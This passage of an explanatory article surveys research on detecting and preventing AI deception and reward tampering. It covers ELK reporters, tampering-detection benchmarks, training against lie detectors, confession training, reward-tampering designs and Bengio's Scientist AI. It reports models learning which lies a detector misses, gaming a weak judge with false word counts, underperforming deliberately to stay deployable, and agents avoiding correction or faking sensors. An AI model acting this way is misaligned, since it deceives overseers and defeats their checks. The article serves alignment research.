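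Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since looking up the diamond's position seems simpler than imitating a person's reasoning. But if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, translating its calculations into a statement about the diamond may be more complicated than imitating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

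ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, so it rejects a method if it can describe one plausible way the method could fail. These counterexamples don't show how often a method would fail in practice.

### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four experimental tasks, one of them based on the vault. In each, a language model reads a text and predicts several measurements.

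| Task | What the model reads | Measurements | An example of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a robber and a protector alter the contents of a vault | The hardness, shine and printed description of what is inside | The robber leaves an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine and the description |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to earn a given profit | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three checks | The AI plans to forge the bank's website |
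| Text properties | A text and a list of edits, each with a condition | Whether the edited text has three features that the last edit would add | Other edits add similar features although the last condition is not met |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, some tests and a proposed solution | The test results | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

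Each task has a trusted set of easy examples, in which the measurements always match the truth. In the vault task, these are 5,000 programs built from simple actions that cannot fake a diamond. There are also 20,000 untrusted programs, of which 40% are real successes and 10% are fake successes that pass every measurement. The detector gets no labels showing which successes are real and which are fake.

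Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The simplest methods trained a model on the trusted examples alone, or on the measurements in both sets. Most of the others trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. One probe learned to detect tampering from untrusted examples in which the measurements disagreed, because a clumsy attempt may fake two measurements and miss the third, and a successful attempt may look similar inside the model. Another probe learned to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, in case fake successes look stranger than real ones. A third method erased the information about whether every measurement had succeeded, then trained a probe on what remained, using the trusted examples.

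| Task | Score for predicting whether all measurements succeed | Result for telling real successes from fake ones |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | The probe for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | 0.75 | The same probe beat the simple methods but fell well short of one trained on the true answers |
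| Function correctness | 0.80 | No method did significantly better than the simple ones |

Roger and colleagues describe the vault result inconsistently. They write in one passage that the four methods do not come close to a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that the methods almost match it. On the stories, some detectors trained on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

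The weakest results were on function correctness, the task closest to what developers face. This may be because the models predicted test results poorly. The most successful probe also looks for failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence behind, and the text and function tasks contain none. A careful agent might not leave such evidence either.

The experiment is also old, and its models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The researchers constructed the fake successes themselves, whereas agents now produce their own by faking packages and inventing results. The experiment did not reward models for escaping detection, but later work tested what happens when training does.

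### Training against a lie detector

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to train a lie detector, a probe on the model's activations, and then used the detector's output to help label the rest.

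In their scheme, a truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that the detector catches is worth −1, and a lie that it misses is worth 2. This imitates cheap human raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless an alarm sounds. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies at random, lying is worth an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is more than 1 only if t is below one third, so a detector that catches half of all lies should make honesty more rewarding than lying. In the experiment, however, the reinforcement learning method described earlier produced over 85% deceptive answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The model had learned which lies the detector missed.

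| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

These results come from 100 test questions. Direct preference optimisation, the method in the last row, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. With this method, the model never tries its own answers during training, so it has little chance to learn what fools the detector.

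A penalty for moving away from an honest reference model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the penalty was very weak, every answer followed the same template, beginning with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

In this experiment, allowing false alarms on 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised the detection rate for lies from about 68% to 91%. The detector was also still useful against a model that had learned to evade it, because many of that model's lies scored just below the alarm threshold but well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring out of training to check for evasion.

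The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters and had already learned to be fairly honest. Larger models allow more accurate detectors, but these models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. A lie in the experiment also meant an answer that contradicted facts given in the conversation. In the vault, nobody would have such facts to train the detector on.

### Rewarding confessions

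Cundy and Gleave's scheme rewarded a successful lie more than the truth. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with the alternative mentioned earlier, a separate reward for confessing. After the model answers, it is prompted to report which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and where it was unsure. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

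OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model disobeyed instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all attempts, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of attempts, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its misbehaviour.

The judge of a confession can make mistakes too, so the method depends on honest confessions convincing it more easily than false ones. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the check, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated. If that evidence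 convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted many of them. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. The judge could verify an error that the model pointed out, even though it could not reliably count the words itself.

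Confessions are less dependable in other cases. Most missed confessions occurred because the model did not realise it had broken an instruction. In a follow-up with improved training, confessions became more explicit on most tests but less explicit on one about deliberate underperformance. In that test, the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly only to what developers think to ask about.

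OpenAI considers it an advantage that confession training needs no record of whether the model actually misbehaved. But this leaves the vault problem unsolved. If the judge cannot verify a confession or a denial, it may reward both equally, and the model's honesty then depends on habits learned in easier cases. Developers also have to avoid using confessions to lower the reward for the answer, since that would again give the model a reason to conceal misbehavior.

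### Removing the reason to tamper

A developer can also try to design the agent so that tampering gains it nothing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses such designs with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it influences. Reward can give an agent a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to its reward.

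In the thermometer example, the agent could influence its reward in three ways. It could change the room's temperature, which changes the reading and therefore the reward. It could instead warm the thermometer with a lamp, which changes the reading without heating the room. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the input of the reward function. Finally, the agent might rewrite the program that turns readings into reward. That is tampering with the reward function itself, and it needs different remedies.

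Their example of the second problem is an agent on a grid that should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. By mistake, its reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user standing on one square will correct this if the agent visits, and two other squares let the agent change the rewards. An ordinary agent uses those squares to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects everything.

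One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. But an agent that expects its future self to obey a new reward function has a reason to prevent the change. In the example, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, it neither seeks nor avoids a correction. It then meets the user and collects diamonds.

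An agent can also treat the user's feedback as information about what the user wants, rather than as the reward itself. It then gains nothing from feedback that it recognises as false. But it still gains from better information, so it might interrogate the user forcefully to get it.

None of this stops an agent from sticking a picture of a diamond on its camera, because the reward function remains intact and only its input is false. Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies. The reward function can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, including when it fetched the picture. Or it can depend on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are, which doesn't change when the agent puts up the picture itself.

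| Design | Tampering it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge plans by the current reward function and ignore later changes | The reward function | A reward function that affects the world only through the agent's actions |
| Learn what the user wants from feedback | The reward function | A correct model of when feedback is trustworthy |
| Use the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy | The reward function | Good predictions of what the user would have done |
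| Reward the whole history | The input | A way to recognise a good history |
| Reward the agent's beliefs | The input | A way to read those beliefs correctly |

The method in the last row requires reading a model's beliefs correctly, which is what ARC's reporter was supposed to do in the vault example. The analysis by Everitt and colleagues also covers only the objective a designer sets, and does not address the possibility that a trained model may pursue a different one.

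### Approving steps instead of outcomes

In the extreme case, a reward based on history could be given only for one exact sequence of actions that people know to be good. In the grid, this might be moving one step up, moving one step right and then stopping. The agent could not gain by tampering, but Everitt and colleagues point out that programming that sequence directly would usually be easier.

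*MONA*, which the earlier blocked-camera example came from, proposes a less rigid version. An overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future, and training does not credit a step with rewards that arrive later. Blocking the camera is therefore reinforced only if the overseer rates that step as useful, whereas training on outcomes would reinforce it through the extra point the agent earns afterward.

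Training on an overseer's approval makes an agent less successful when the overseer cannot see why a good step works. Suppose an agent can repair a program by a familiar method that works 60% of the time or by an unfamiliar one that works 90% of the time. The overseer estimates the first rate correctly but puts the second at only 30%. Training on approval then teaches the agent the familiar method, so it misses a third of the successes it could have had.

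If the overseer started approving the unfamiliar method because programs repaired that way had passed their tests, it would also approve a method that worked by forging test results. Rewarding individual steps protects against tampering to the extent that the overseer judges each step by understanding it. In the vault, where people cannot follow the machinery, this approach would restrict the system to plans that people could have approved on their own.

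### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system that only estimates probabilities and is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. The system, called Scientist AI, is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps lead.

The design distinguishes a recorded statement from the fact it states. A news report enters the training data as "this newspaper reported on this date that a missile landed", not as "a missile landed". The system then has to estimate the probability that a missile landed, as a possible explanation of the report. Suppose a strike is 50% likely before any report, and a newspaper would report one 80% of the time if it happened and 10% of the time if it did not. One report raises the probability to 89%. A second, independent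 report raises it to 98%, but a second report that copies the first should leave it at 89%.

Direct measurements, calculations and proofs can enter as facts, so the wording of a measurement matters. If "the temperature at the airport reached 21.9°C" entered as a fact, the system would have to treat it as true. "The airport sensor reported 21.9°C" would leave tampering as a possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the procedure that converts the data but have not supplied a finished procedure.

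The system also trains on a fixed set of data, and its developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after they gave their answers. This removes the reward for rigging a result, which joint scoring rules leave in place. Later events can still enter the data for a future training run as ordinary observations. If each of several forecasts would come true because it was made, as in the bank run example, separate code chooses among them by criteria that people can inspect. Other code uses the predictor to estimate how much an action would raise the risk of harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

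#### What the safety argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The formula is sound, but it is useful only if both numbers are small, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

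R may be small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If a randomly chosen predictor had an independent 10% chance of making the necessary mistake on each of 20 questions, the chance of it making all 20 mistakes would be one in 10²⁰. But the mistakes may share a cause. If a single flaw produces all 20 and occurs in one predictor in a thousand, R is at least one in a thousand.

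The case for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Soubki and colleagues' rule for the spread of traits implies that dangerous predictors could still become more common if they happened to share features that training does reward. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the effect is limited.

The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor. The proof also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the training data, so it can miss a hazard that the data do not reveal.

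The design also does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that it does not have to, because a system that sometimes withholds what it knows can still be trustworthy when it expresses high confidence. That depends on the system taking "the diamond is in the vault" to be about the diamond. It might instead learn that such sentences express what a careful person would conclude from the evidence, as ARC's human simulator does. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn the factual reading because one fact can explain many separate records, but they treat this as an assumption that still needs to be tested experimentally.
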